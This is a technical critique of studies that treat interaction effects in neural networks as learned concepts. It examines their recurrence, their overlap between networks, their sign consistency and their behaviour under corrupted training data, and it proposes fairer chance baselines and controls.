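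Reporting where the winning row ranked in the dictionary would have been useful, because a high ρ(k) doesn't require the dictionary to include that row. For example, a network that responded only to a cross in the centre would have one recurring interaction, the centre square, and would score 100% on the restricted boards.

### Text

Sentences have no part that corresponds from one sample to the next, as the nose does across faces. The third word may be "not" in one review and "film" in the next, and even the same word can play a different role. Lou and colleagues choose the variables separately for each prompt, so two prompts may have no variable in common. Zhang and colleagues computed ρ(k) only for faces and motorbikes. For language models, they compared different networks on the same prompt, so they didn't need to match variables across prompts.

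Li and Zhang give text examples but no score for recurrence. In one of their sentences, "It is not too fast and not too slow", the first "not too" has an effect of 6.49 on the score for positive sentiment, and the second has an effect of 4.87. This is encouraging evidence of recurrence, but it comes from only one phrase in one sentence.

A researcher could align interactions by their words instead of their positions. For example, the researcher could count how often the pair "green hand" is salient in fifty sentences where it means a beginner, and in fifty where someone has a hand covered in green paint. If the network has learned the idiom, the pair should push towards "beginner" much more often in the first set. This would test the claim more directly than a dictionary, since the concept is known beforehand and the sentences can differ in everything else.

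The best evidence on text so far comes from Qin and colleagues' August 2026 study of prompt formats, introduced in the section on computing interactions. Because only the format changes, the variables align perfectly and the two samples are as similar as two different samples can be, so interactions should recur across them if they recur across any samples.

When changing the format altered the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign, as many as one would expect if the signs were unrelated. Another 42.6% to 47.4%, depending on the model, kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half. Only 2.7% to 6.8% remained stable. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

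The models' overall instability scores are easier to interpret as ratios. An interaction scores 1 if its two effects have the same sign and one is three times the other. The most stable model scored 1.27, which is what it would get if every salient interaction changed by a factor of about 4.5. The least stable model scored 1.75, which corresponds to a factor of 15. Two unrelated sparse lists of interactions would score close to 2, because an interaction that was large in one would usually be near zero in the other.

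These results can't be compared directly with the 83% for faces. An interaction that fell from 60% of the largest effect to 20% would count as unstable for Qin and colleagues, but it would be salient both times and so count as recurring in a concept dictionary. One that reversed its sign could also count as recurring. Some of the instability may also come from the fit, as discussed earlier. Still, the claim about concepts is harder to defend if the units a model supposedly uses to answer a question can change this much when "Answers" becomes "ANSWERS".

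The instability varies between models, which suggests that the fit is not its only source. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the score fell steadily from 1.68 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 1.27 for the 72-billion-parameter one. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were nearly always more stable than their base versions, and adding a single worked example to the prompt usually improved stability a great deal. In all these comparisons, stability improved most for low-order interactions, while high-order ones stayed about as unstable.

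Besides changing the formatting, Qin and colleagues used open-ended instructions and reordered the phrases or paraphrased them, for example changing "bald or balding" to "losing their hair or bald". The same influences reduced instability, again mainly among small groups. With a paraphrase, however, the researcher has to decide which new phrase corresponds to which old one, so recurrence again depends on an alignment made by hand.

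## Testing whether different networks share the same interactions

Comparing two networks on one sample needs no hand alignment of parts, because both networks receive the same input. For two networks A and B, Li and Zhang measure the overlap with

γ(A | B) = |Ω_A ∩ Ω_B| / |Ω_A|

where Ω_A and Ω_B are the networks' sets of salient interactions on the sample. They then average over samples. If A has 40 salient interactions, B has 60, and 30 appear in both sets, then γ(A | B) is 75% and γ(B | A) is 50%.

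The same comparison is much harder inside the networks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so the 17th neuron of A has no natural partner in B. Different architectures may not even have the same number of neurons. BERT-base represents each token by 768 numbers and BERT-large by 1,024. But a researcher can mask the word "stitch" in both models and see what happens to each output. (Researchers can now partly match internal features too, as in *SharedSAE* (2026), though two models may use a matched feature differently in prediction.)

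A small difference remains between language models because each needs its own stand-in for a masked word, and the two stand-ins may not represent the word's absence in quite the same way.

### Pairs of networks in 2023

Li and Zhang compared pairs of networks, A and B, that had either the same architecture but different starting weights, or different architectures. They counted an interaction as salient in B if it exceeded 5% of B's largest effect, and raised the threshold for A from 5% to 30%. The overlap between the two networks' salient interactions rose with A's threshold, from about 0.5 to 0.95. Random sets of the same sizes usually had an overlap below 0.05.

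They give exact figures for two image classifiers, VGG-13 and VGG-16, trained to pick out handwritten threes. Each row below compares two networks of the same architecture. Adversarial training means training on images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

| Threshold for A | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, ordinary training | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
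| VGG-13, adversarial training | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Only the first column uses the same threshold for both networks, the one Li and Zhang use to define salience. At that threshold, 39% of the interactions in one ordinary VGG-13 are missing from the other. The two networks have the same design and do the same task, and Li and Zhang report 100% accuracy for VGG-13. If salient interactions are concepts, two networks can do a task perfectly with quite different sets of concepts. That is possible, since a handwritten three contains many redundant clues, but the result is weaker than it looks from the 0.95 figure.

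In the other columns, A's interactions must be strong, but B's need only pass 5%. The made-up effects below show how much this lower threshold helps. Each is a percentage of the largest effect in its own network.

| Group | Effect in A | Effect in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 100 |
| 3 | 40 | 8 |
| 4 | 35 | −6 |
| 5 | 10 | 45 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 |

With a threshold of 30% for A and 5% for B, A has four salient interactions and B shares all of them, so the overlap is 100%. Group 4 counts as shared even though it pushes the two networks in opposite directions, because γ doesn't depend on sign. Requiring the same sign lowers the overlap to 75%. With a threshold of 30% for both networks, the overlap is 50%.

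Using a lower threshold for B makes sense, because if both thresholds were 30%, an interaction at 31% in A and 29% in B would count as a disagreement. But the lower threshold makes the rise from left to right in the table hard to avoid. If the effects in the two networks are correlated at all, a very strong interaction in A will rarely fall below 5% in B. The rise shows that the strongest effects in one network are seldom negligible in the other, but it doesn't show that they are similar in size.

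### A fairer chance level

The random comparison has a bigger problem. The expected overlap between A's interactions and a random set is the fraction of all groups that the random set contains. If there were nine parts, a figure below 0.05 means that B had at most 25 salient groups out of 512. Groups of four or five parts are the most numerous, so they will be the most common in random sets drawn from all 512. If the real salient groups are mostly single parts and pairs, A's and B's sets will overlap far more than A's set overlaps with a random one, even if the two networks have nothing else in common.

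A better chance level comes from shuffling the names of B's variables. "Nose" might become "chin" and "chin" become "left eye", for example. This preserves the number of B's interactions, their sizes and their strengths, and destroys only the connection with particular parts. Averaged over all shuffles, the overlap is

(1 / |Ω_A|) · Σ_k a_k · b_k / C(n, k)

where a_k and b_k are the numbers of salient groups of k variables in A and B. Suppose each network has 25 salient groups out of nine parts, made up of all nine single parts and 16 of the 36 pairs. The expected number of matches is 9 × 9/9 + 16 × 16/36, or about 16.1, which is 64% of A's interactions. Li and Zhang's random sets would give about 5% for the same networks.

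This example is invented, and the real interactions may include many larger groups, which rarely match by chance. But 64% is higher than the 0.61 for VGG-13, so we can't tell from the published figures how much of the overlap involves particular parts of the digit. The shuffle doesn't require running either network again.

The effect of adversarial training is also hard to judge. At the 5% threshold it raised the overlap by 0.05 for VGG-13 and 0.06 for VGG-16, and at higher thresholds the gain mostly shrank or disappeared. Li and Zhang conclude that adversarial training makes the encoded concepts more general. But each overlap value comes from a single pair of networks, and the overlap for a second pair of normally trained VGG-13s might differ from the first by as much as 0.05.

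Even if the gain is real, it could come from a change in how many variables the interactions involve. In a separate experiment on VGG-16, Li and Zhang measured how much adversarial changes to the image disturb the interactions' effects. Their sensitivity score rose from 0.81 for single variables to 2.45 for groups of three and 14.89 for groups of six. Adversarial training may therefore suppress large groups, leaving a higher proportion of small ones, which match more easily by chance. Comparing each pair of networks with its own shuffled version would test this explanation.

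### Searching for shared interactions

When the description includes OR interactions, the fitting procedure is another source of disagreement between networks. The two fits to the same BERT model described earlier shared at most 21% of their strongest interactions, so separate fits to two models could differ even if the models were identical. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted the descriptions of several networks together, in a way that favours interactions the networks share. They change the single-network procedure in three places.

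1. Each adjustment γ_T becomes the sum of a value common to all the networks and a value specific to one of them.
2. For each possible interaction, the fit takes the largest absolute effect in any of the networks, and adds up these maxima.
3. It then adds α times the sum of the absolute effects of all interactions in all networks, where α is between 0 and 1.

The fit minimises this total. Chen and colleagues then select the strongest interactions in each network and count those that appear in every network's list.

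The penalty in step 2 encourages sharing. If a group has an effect of 2 in one network, another network can have an effect of up to 2 for the same group without increasing the penalty. An effect for a different group would increase it.

Step 3 prevents the fit from adding unnecessary effects that step 2 does not penalize to the other networks. The common value in step 1 rests on the assumption that well-trained networks divide their logic between ANDs and ORs in similar ways. Chen and colleagues limit the specific value to half the average change in output between intact and fully masked samples, which still leaves a lot of freedom. If that average is 10, each specific value can range from -5 to 5.

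In a small example, network A adds 1 to its output for each of two words present, and network B outputs 2 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. All three rows below reproduce both networks' outputs exactly. Each cell lists the effects of the first word, the second word, their AND and their OR.

| Description | Network A | Network B | Sum of largest effects | Sum of all absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
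| Separate words in A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| AND and OR in A | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Extra effects in B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 | 3 | 5 |

If α is zero, the second and third rows tie, although the third gives B four effects when one would be enough. Any positive α breaks the tie in favour of the second row, which is the purpose of step 3. But the two networks share an AND interaction in that row and nothing in the first, so the joint fit produces a shared "concept" even though one network's output is a plain sum of two words.

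Many descriptions match a network's outputs, and sparsity isn't enough to choose between them. Chen and colleagues defend searching this way by arguing that a pattern found in several networks is less likely to be a quirk of one network, and so is a more faithful choice. This is a reasonable way to choose an explanation, but the sharing it finds can't also serve as evidence that networks share interactions, because the search produces some of that sharing.

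The search can add only limited agreement, because the effects must still reproduce each network's outputs. The experiments partly show how much it adds.

### Three pairs of networks

Chen and colleagues tested joint extraction on three pairs of networks. BERT-base and BERT-large classified film reviews with 91.3% and 93.3% accuracy, LLaMA and OPT-1.3B predicted the next word in passages from a reading dataset, and the image classifiers ResNet-20 and VGG-16 recognised handwritten threes. In all three pairs, joint extraction found more shared interactions than fitting each network separately. Interactions among a few input variables were more likely to appear in both networks than interactions among many.

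For one film review, the lists of the 50 strongest interactions in each BERT model shared 16 interactions after separate fits and 25 after joint extraction. Two random lists of 50 would share about one. Sixteen of the matches appeared without any search for them, though it is unknown how many of these a shuffle would also produce. The other nine come from the switch to joint extraction.

The 32% overlap between two different models isn't comparable to the overlap of at most 21% between two fits to the same model, because the lists of 50 contain fewer negligible interactions than the earlier lists of 100, and the earlier experiment deliberately used random starting values.

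The amount of sharing also depends on α. When Chen and colleagues raised α from 0 to 1, the networks shared fewer interactions, while sparsity hardly changed. The networks and their outputs stayed the same throughout, so a figure for sharing means little without the value of α. Chen and colleagues also found that the pure AND effects, which involve no search, agreed less between networks than the jointly extracted interactions did.

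ResNet-20 and VGG-16 agreed closely despite their different architectures. Chen and colleagues suggest that well-trained networks may therefore converge towards a set of "ultimate interactions" for a given task. Two networks that both score 100% on recognising one digit are weak evidence for such a general claim. The two language models also agreed more than the two BERT models did, as did LLaMA and another large model, Aquila-7B. Chen and colleagues think that larger models are better at discarding incorrect interactions. But the BERT models also differed in task and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

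A useful control would be to run joint extraction on pairs of networks that shouldn't agree. A researcher could shuffle the word labels in BERT-large, then fit it jointly with an unshuffled BERT-base. Any agreement beyond what the same shuffled pair shows when fitted separately would come from the joint search. If real pairs still shared far more interactions than shuffled ones, the circularity would matter much less.

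### Language models in 2026

Two papers from 2026 count an interaction as shared only if it has the same sign in both models. This fixes a weakness in the earlier work, where γ and the penalty on the largest effect both use absolute values, so a group that raises one model's score and lowers the other's counts as agreement.

In June, Lou and colleagues compared pairs drawn from more than a dozen language models, using 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. They describe fitting each model separately, which avoids most of the circularity. For each prompt, they found between 2 and 22 shared interactions, and 58 to 78 that only one of the models had. These ranges are consistent with each model having 80 interactions in total, which would put the overlap between 2.5% and 27.5%. Two random lists of 80 would share about three interactions, about half of them with the same sign,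 so 2 shared interactions is close to chance and 22 is far above it.

The paper's main result sounds much stronger. Among the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction score, by a measure that compares net effects:

κ = average of |v_shared| / (|v_shared| + |v_non|)

Here v_shared is the sum of the effects of the shared interactions on the intact prompt, and v_non is the same sum for the other interactions. Positive and negative effects cancel within each sum. For example, if the shared effects are all positive and add up to 4, while the other interactions have positive effects totaling 10 and negative effects totaling −8, then κ is 4/(4 + 2), or 67%, although the shared interactions make up only 18% of the total strength.

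Lou and colleagues regard the cancelling effects as something like noise. Some of them probably are, since shared interactions were also stronger on average and usually involved fewer words. But effects that cancel on the full prompt may still be essential for predicting the model's output when a word is missing. In the earlier example of a "boring and disappointing" film, the pair's AND effect of +2 cancels one of the two effects of −2, but masking either word removes the AND effect.

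Models such as Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and LLaMA3-8B agreed more with one another than older models did, including across model families. Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models are converging on common patterns, but other differences could contribute. Two of the models with low agreement, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, were trained to fill in hidden words rather than continue a text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, which had high agreement, is built on a LLaMA model, so it isn't independent of that family.

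In August, Zhang and colleagues reported results for two more pairs of networks, Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They extracted the shared interactions as Chen and colleagues did, so the concern about circularity applies again. They describe the proportion of shared interactions as high, and it was highest for single words and pairs of words. They draw no strong conclusions about groups of eight to ten words, because very few of these were salient.

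High agreement on single words is weak evidence that two models share phrases. It means that both respond to the same words, which a much simpler model could also do. Chance alone would also make agreement decline with order. Suppose each model has salient AND effects for eight of the ten single words and five of the 252 groups of five words. If one model's effects were shuffled among groups of the same size, 80% of its single words would still match the other model's, but only about 2% of its groups of five would. Noise also grows with order, which adds to the decline. Agreement on pairs and triples would show that models share phrases only if it exceeded the chance level for groups of the same size.

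Both papers also choose next words on which the models already agree. Lou and colleagues add up each word's ranks in the two models and take the word with the lowest total. Zhang and colleagues use only prompts for which both models rank the same word first. The second rule leaves out every prompt on which the models would give different answers, where their reasoning is most likely to differ.

A fair comparison requires scoring the same word in both models, even if only one of them prefers it. If Qwen prefers "rules" and DeepSeek prefers "laws", a researcher can compute the interactions for "rules" in both models, then do the same for "laws". This would show whether models that prefer different words still share all but one or two of their interactions, or have entirely different ones.

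### Similar outputs give similar interactions

Two accurate networks give similar outputs on ordinary inputs, and probably on lightly masked ones too, so we should expect some overlap between their interactions even if they work differently inside. If the outputs of two networks differ by at most δ on every masked version of a sample, the AND effects of a group of k variables differ by at most 2^k · δ. With δ = 0.1, the effect of a pair can differ by at most 0.4, and that of a group of five by at most 3.2. Networks with similar outputs must therefore share strong interactions within small groups, but may not share those within large groups. The three studies that report sharing by group size did find more of it among small groups.

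Agreement on heavily masked inputs is still informative, but different internal mechanisms can produce it, as the first section noted. For example, two variables a and b could each be 1 if present and 0 if masked. The product a · b, the smaller of a and b, and the larger of 0 and a + b − 1 all give 1 when both variables are present and 0 otherwise, so these three functions have identical interactions. But they are different calculations, and give 0.25, 0.5 and 0 respectively when both variables are 0.5.

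A researcher could compare the BERT models with simpler ones by training a set of decision trees and a logistic regression on word counts to classify the same film reviews, then computing their interactions in the same way. The regression has only single-word effects in log odds, so its overlap with BERT would show how much agreement comes from single words. If the trees shared as many pairs and triples with BERT-base as BERT-large does, the overlap would come more from the reviews than from anything particular to neural networks.

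Another test would subtract network B's outputs from network A's. The AND effects computed from the resulting table are the differences between the two networks' effects. If networks consist of a few discrete patterns, these effects should also be sparse. Suppose A and B have 40 salient interactions each and share 24. Then at most 56 groups should account for the difference: 16 found only in A, 16 found only in B, and 24 shared groups whose strengths may vary. If the difference is spread over hundreds of groups, a list of shared and unshared concepts describes it badly. The outputs needed for this test already exist for every pair of networks in these studies.

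It would also help to test whether the overlap falls when networks rely on different clues. A researcher could train two networks on the same photographs, adding a different clue to each training set, such as a coloured border for one and a small symbol for the other. On test photographs containing both clues, the networks would give the same answers for different reasons. If the input variables include the border and the symbol, the networks' salient interactions should differ. Zhang and colleagues train two networks on separate halves of a dataset, but they use the overlap to measure generalisation, and both halves contain the same kinds of clues.

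## Testing whether an interaction consistently favours one class

Li and Zhang use a separate measure, discrimination power, to test whether an interaction consistently favours one class, because their concept dictionary and their overlap between networks both ignore signs.

Take m samples of one class. Let m⁺ be the number of samples on which the interaction S is salient with a positive effect, and m⁻ the number on which it is salient with a negative effect. Its discrimination power β and its frequency α are

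β(S) = max(m⁺, m⁻) / (m⁺ + m⁻)

α(S) = (m⁺ + m⁻) / m

If an interaction is salient on 20 of 50 faces and positive on 17 of those, β is 17/20 = 0.85 and α is 20/50 = 0.4. The other 30 faces do not affect β. An interaction that was negative on 17 faces and positive on three would also have a β of 0.85, because β measures how consistently the interaction has the same sign, whether positive or negative.

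β also ignores the size of the effects. If the 17 positive effects were 0.5 each and the three negative ones were −4 each, they would add up to −3.5. The interaction would then lower the average score for the class, despite a β of 0.85 in the positive direction.

### Motorbikes and the overall result

Li and Zhang illustrate the test with PointNet. The group of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score for "motorbike" on all five scans they show, while the group of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it. Ren and colleagues' paper containing the 2023 sparsity theorem gives similar examples from a related network, PointNet++. The group of light and front wheel usually raised the score, and the group of front wheel, back frame and middle frame usually lowered it. The front wheel belongs to all four groups, so whether it contributes to a higher or lower score depends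 on the parts it is grouped with.

To summarise a whole network, Li and Zhang average β over all interactions, weighting each by its frequency:

β̄ = Σ α(S)β(S) / Σ α(S)

They tested networks trained on tabular data, images and 3D scans, and β̄ was usually above 0.8. They also averaged β within five frequency bands, from interactions salient on at most 20% of the samples to those salient on more than 80%. (Corrupting the training data lowered β̄, as the next section describes.)

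The weighted average β̄ is the share of all salient appearances in which an interaction has its more common sign, because α(S)β(S) equals max(m⁺, m⁻)/m. At 0.8, one appearance in five has the less common sign. An interaction with β(S) = 0.8 would have the same sign on two randomly drawn samples where it is salient about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50% if both signs were equally likely.

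### What chance would produce

β can't fall below 0.5, because the larger of two counts is always at least half their sum. With few appearances, luck pushes it much higher. An interaction that is salient on only one sample has a β of 1 whatever its sign.

Suppose the signs were random, with positive and negative equally likely. Four appearances have 16 possible sign patterns. In two of them all the signs agree, so β is 1. In eight the split is three to one, so β is 0.75, and in the remaining six it is even, so β is 0.5. The average is 0.6875. In general, the expected value for either 2r or 2r + 1 appearances is

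1/2 + C(2r, r) / 2^(2r+1)

This gives 1 for one appearance, 0.75 for two or three, about 0.69 for four or five, 0.62 for ten and 0.59 for twenty.

The number of appearances depends on both the number of samples and the frequency band, so chance levels in the same band differ between Li and Zhang's birds, faces and motorbikes.

| Share of samples on which the interaction is salient | 20 birds | 50 faces | 100 motorbikes |
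|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 0.69–1.00 | 0.62–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |
| Over 40%, up to 60% | 0.61–0.64 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.55–0.56 |
| Over 80% | 0.59–0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

For interactions salient on most samples, 0.8 is far above chance. For the rarest interactions on birds, it could be pure luck.

Weighting by frequency removes much of this problem. If 20 interactions were each salient on 20 faces and another 100 were each salient on a single face, all with random signs, the plain average of β would be about 0.93, close to the maximum of 1. The weighted average would be 0.67, because the 100 rare interactions account for only a fifth of the appearances. But this chance level is still well above 0.5, so a β̄ of 0.8 would be only about 40% of the way from chance to perfect consistency.

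The weighting also plays down patterns that are rare but real. In an ideal tic-tac-toe network, each winning line would always push towards a win for crosses, but it might be salient on only an eighth of the winning boards.

Comparing pairs of samples would avoid the bias. For each interaction, a researcher can take every pair of samples on which it is salient and record how often its two effects have the same sign. Random signs would agree half the time on average, regardless of the number of samples. In the example with 17 positive effects and three negative ones, 139 of the 190 pairs (73%) agree. Interactions that are salient on only one sample have no pairs, so this test excludes them.

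### Signs that depend only on the size of the group

An interaction can favour one class more consistently than coin flips would without being a concept. For example, a network's score might jump from 0 to 1 as soon as any part of a motorbike is visible and then stay there. In a description that uses only ANDs, each part alone has an effect of 1, each pair −1, each group of three 1, and so on. All 511 groups of the nine parts then have a β of exactly 1, even though the network doesn't distinguish one part from another. Allowing ORs would reduce this extreme case to a single interaction, but a score that levels off more gradually could still give most pairs a negative effect.

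The cancellation coefficient η, which Zhang and colleagues measured for their 2026 bound, gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. It compares the net total of the effects at each order with the sum of their absolute values, treating ANDs and ORs separately. The share of the total strength that has the dominant sign for its order and type is therefore (1 + η)/2. Using their average values of η, this share is 62% for image classifiers and 69% for language models.

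If these figures held for Li and Zhang's networks, group size alone would explain a β̄ of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, but not 0.8. The comparison is loose because η weights effects by strength, whereas β̄ counts appearances. Shuffling variable names, as suggested for comparing networks, would also give a proper control here if done separately in each sample.

Zhou and colleagues slightly altered inputs to mislead several networks and found that the proportion of salient interactions that changed sign rose with the number of variables in the group. Li and Zhang's average, β̄, combines groups of all sizes, so a high value could come mostly from single variables and pairs, while larger groups, which are the more interesting candidates for concepts, behave much less consistently.

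### A steady sign does not separate classes

The "discrimination power" β is computed from samples of one class only, so it doesn't show whether an interaction helps the network tell classes apart. For example, if the interaction between the nose and mouth added 1 to the "eyeglasses" score on every face, with or without glasses, its β would be 1 even though it wouldn't help the network distinguish the two groups. If every interaction had the same effect on every face, the score would never change and the network couldn't classify the faces.

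To find out whether an interaction separates two classes, a researcher has to measure its effect on samples of both, keeping the output fixed. Since the effects on each sample add up to the score, the gap between the average scores of classes A and B splits exactly into one term per interaction:

average score on A − average score on B = Σ_S (average effect of S on A − average effect of S on B)

Here are made-up average effects on the log odds of "eyeglasses", for a network with only three interactions.

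| Interaction | Faces with eyeglasses | Faces without | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both eyes | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Nose and mouth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Left eye and nose | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2.5 | −2.5 | 5.0 |

All three interactions could have a β of 1 on the faces with eyeglasses. The interaction between the nose and mouth is useless for telling the classes apart. The interaction between the left eye and nose helps to identify eyeglasses even though it always lowers the score, because it lowers the score more on faces without eyeglasses.

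The test must use the same output for every sample. Zhang's group usually uses the log odds of each sample's correct class, which would mean scoring "eyeglasses" on some faces and "no eyeglasses" on others. In a two-class network, these log odds are negatives of each other, so an interaction that influenced every face identically would appear to change sign between the classes.

The average effect can also differ between classes even when individual samples overlap heavily. It would help to report how often the effect is larger on a random face with eyeglasses than on a random face without them. This figure would be about 50% for an interaction that doesn't separate the classes. The eyeglasses, tic-tac-toe and wireless-signal datasets suit this test because their classes share the same input variables. The test is harder to apply to motorbikes because images of other objects, such as chairs,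 have no front wheel to mask.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison for interactions. Later work from Zhang's group mostly checks whether an interaction has the same sign in different networks. *Technical Report* (2025), on the generalisation power of networks, gives the example of red features and a long beak, which together should raise the score for "flamingo" in both training and test images. Searching many test samples for each interaction would take too much computation, so the method trains a second network on the test samples and requires the interaction to be salient there with the same sign. This is a sensible check on whether a pattern generalises, but both networks process the same flamingo, so it doesn't show how the pattern affects the score for other birds.

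### Comparing two classes on the same image

Research on other kinds of concepts has come closer to testing this. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) study concepts that an algorithm finds in a network's internal activations, ten for each class. They explain the margin between two classes, which is one class's logit minus the other's, and divide each concept's influence on the margin into its effects on the two logits.

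The main example is an image classifier that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Several concepts important for "beagle" also raised the logit for "English foxhound", so much of their influence on the choice between the two breeds cancelled out. One of the ten beagle concepts favoured the foxhound overall. More of the ten clearly favoured the beagle when the alternative was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the classifier confuses with beagles less often.

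Visser and colleagues also tested the rankings by removing concepts. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two concepts ranked highest for a pair moved the margin in the expected direction more than removing two random ones did. This supports the rankings, but the exact scores are less reliable because the ten concepts only approximate the activations.

*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) found a similar overlap using an earlier method that removes patches of an image. Its maps of the evidence for three kinds of elephant looked much alike when they were based on each class's logit. The maps differed when they were based on the probabilities computed from those logits, and the ears were decisive.

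Interactions would be easy to analyse this way because the formula is linear, so an interaction's effect on the margin is its effect on one logit minus its effect on the other. Li and Zhang's log odds already make a similar comparison, but with many classes they compare the correct class with all the others combined, which can hide what separates it from one close rival. Even comparing two individual outputs on pictures of beagles doesn't show what the interaction does on pictures of foxhounds.

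### Interactions that lower the score

An interaction that consistently lowers the score for a class is as good a candidate for a concept the network has learned as one that consistently raises it. In the review "It's just not very smart", Li and Zhang found that "not" and "very" together lowered the score for positive sentiment by 2.56.

Other negative effects only correct for overlap between clues. Li and Zhang gave the language model OPT-1.3B a sentence about how diabetes affects the way "the body uses and stores" something, and scored "glucoses" as the next word. "Diabetes" had an effect of 3.10, "body" and "stores" together had an effect of 3.08, and all three words together had an effect of −2.01. The obvious reading is that "diabetes" and the other two words provide some of the same evidence for "glucoses", not that the three words together count against it.

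β can't distinguish these cases, but one more comparison can. The researcher checks the network's score with only the group visible against its score with everything masked. If the handle, front wheel and front frame of a motorbike give a lower score than an entirely masked scan, PointNet treats them as evidence against the class. If they give a higher score, their negative interaction means only that they add less together than their smaller groups would suggest.

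Negative effects also seem to generalise less well. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of a dataset. By strength, 42.7% of the positive effects in one network were also salient with the same sign in the other, compared with 31.6% of the negative effects. Group size may explain some of this difference. The shared proportion was above 70% for single variables but about 33% for groups of six, so a smaller proportion of negative effects would be shared if they tended to involve larger groups.

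The final score is the sum of all these effects, whatever their β. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds up the positive and negative effects separately at each order, which preserves information that the net score loses. Log odds of 1, or a probability of 73%, could come from effects of +2 and −1 or from effects totalling +20 and −19. In the second case, weakening the positive effects by 5% would lower the probability to 50%, even if every interaction kept its usual sign.

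## Conditions under which the tests fail

If the tests measure something a network has learned, a network with little to learn from its data should fail them. Li and Zhang checked this by corrupting the training data in two ways. In a third experiment, they made the task so easy that the network could solve it without complicated interactions.

### Wrong labels, noisy inputs and coloured birds

The first two experiments use a small dataset in which each sample lists the strengths of several wifi signals at one spot indoors. Li and Zhang used a network with five fully connected layers to predict which room the spot is in. It was 97.75% accurate on the clean data.

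They first gave random labels to a fraction of the training samples and trained a new network for each fraction. A network usually has to memorise a wrongly labelled sample, because no general rule leads to the wrong answer. As the fraction of random labels rose, concept dictionaries covered far fewer of the salient interactions, and discrimination power fell.

In the second experiment, the labels were correct but the inputs were noisy. Li and Zhang scaled each signal to have a variance of 1, then replaced each sample x with

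(1 − δ) · x + δ · ε

where ε is random noise, also with a variance of 1, and δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.2 the noisy signal still has a correlation of 0.97 with the original. The correlation falls to 0.71 at δ = 0.5 and to 0.24 at δ = 0.8. Recurrence across samples was usually low in networks trained on noisy inputs, and discrimination power fell as δ rose.

For the third experiment, Li and Zhang used photographs of birds and of the backgrounds around them. They coloured every bird blue and every background red, so a network could tell the two apart without recognising a wing or a head. Accuracy rose from about 96% to 100%. They then measured what share of the salient interactions' total strength came from groups of three or more parts. This share was usually low for the coloured pictures, and they concluded that the networks had collapsed into something close to a weighted sum.

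### Why these failures support the claim

The interaction effects add up exactly to the output for any network, even one trained on random labels. But when the training data was spoiled, the interactions recurred less and their signs became less consistent, so these two properties must depend on what the network learned and not on the formula alone. This is the best answer so far to Li and Zhang's worry that interactions might be a "mathematical game".

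A network trained on bad data may have more salient interactions per sample, which could explain part of the fall in recurrence, since a dictionary of 30 entries can cover at most half of a list of 60 interactions. Reporting the lengths of these lists along with the coverage would help. The choice of samples also matters, because noisy samples differ more from one another, so their interactions would recur less even in an unchanged network. A fair comparison computes every network's interactions on the same clean samples.

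The failures also don't show that interactions are the right units. Shapley values are computed from the same table of outputs and would probably also become less consistent if the network had memorised random labels. The experiments show that the test results depend on what the network has learned, but the same should be true of any sensible summary of its behaviour.

The coloured birds case is different because a network that has become a weighted sum would probably pass all four original tests. Only the extra measurement of group size shows how little the network has learned.

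Even that measurement can miss a shortcut. Suppose a network recognises a bird as soon as it detects any blue part, and further blue parts make no difference. With eight parts, its output is a single OR interaction among all eight, so groups of three or more parts account for 100% of the interaction strength. The low share that Li and Zhang found therefore shows that the parts' contributions are roughly additive, which they need not be in a network that uses a shortcut.

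### Larger groups are more fragile

Zhou and colleagues found that high-order interactions also grew stronger as more of the training labels were wrong. They trained three image classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs, with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels wrong. Networks with fewer wrong labels learned low-order interactions sooner.

Large groups of variables are also easier to disturb. Li and Zhang's adversarial sensitivity score rose from 0.81 for single variables to 14.89 for groups of six, or about 1.8-fold for each added variable. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had already reported that attacks greatly reduced high-order interactions, both in ordinary networks and in those trained to resist attacks.

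The 2021 paper uses "order" in another sense, however. It takes two variables i and j, keeps a set S of m other variables visible, and computes

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

The interaction of order m between variables i and j is the change in i's effect when j is present, averaged over all sets S of m other variables that are also present. By universal matching, the change for each S equals the sum of the AND effects of every group that contains i, j and any selection from S, including none. With m = 8, the interaction therefore combines the effects of groups of two to ten variables. A result about high orders in this sense is about pairs of variables when many others are present, and doesn't translate directly into a result about large groups.

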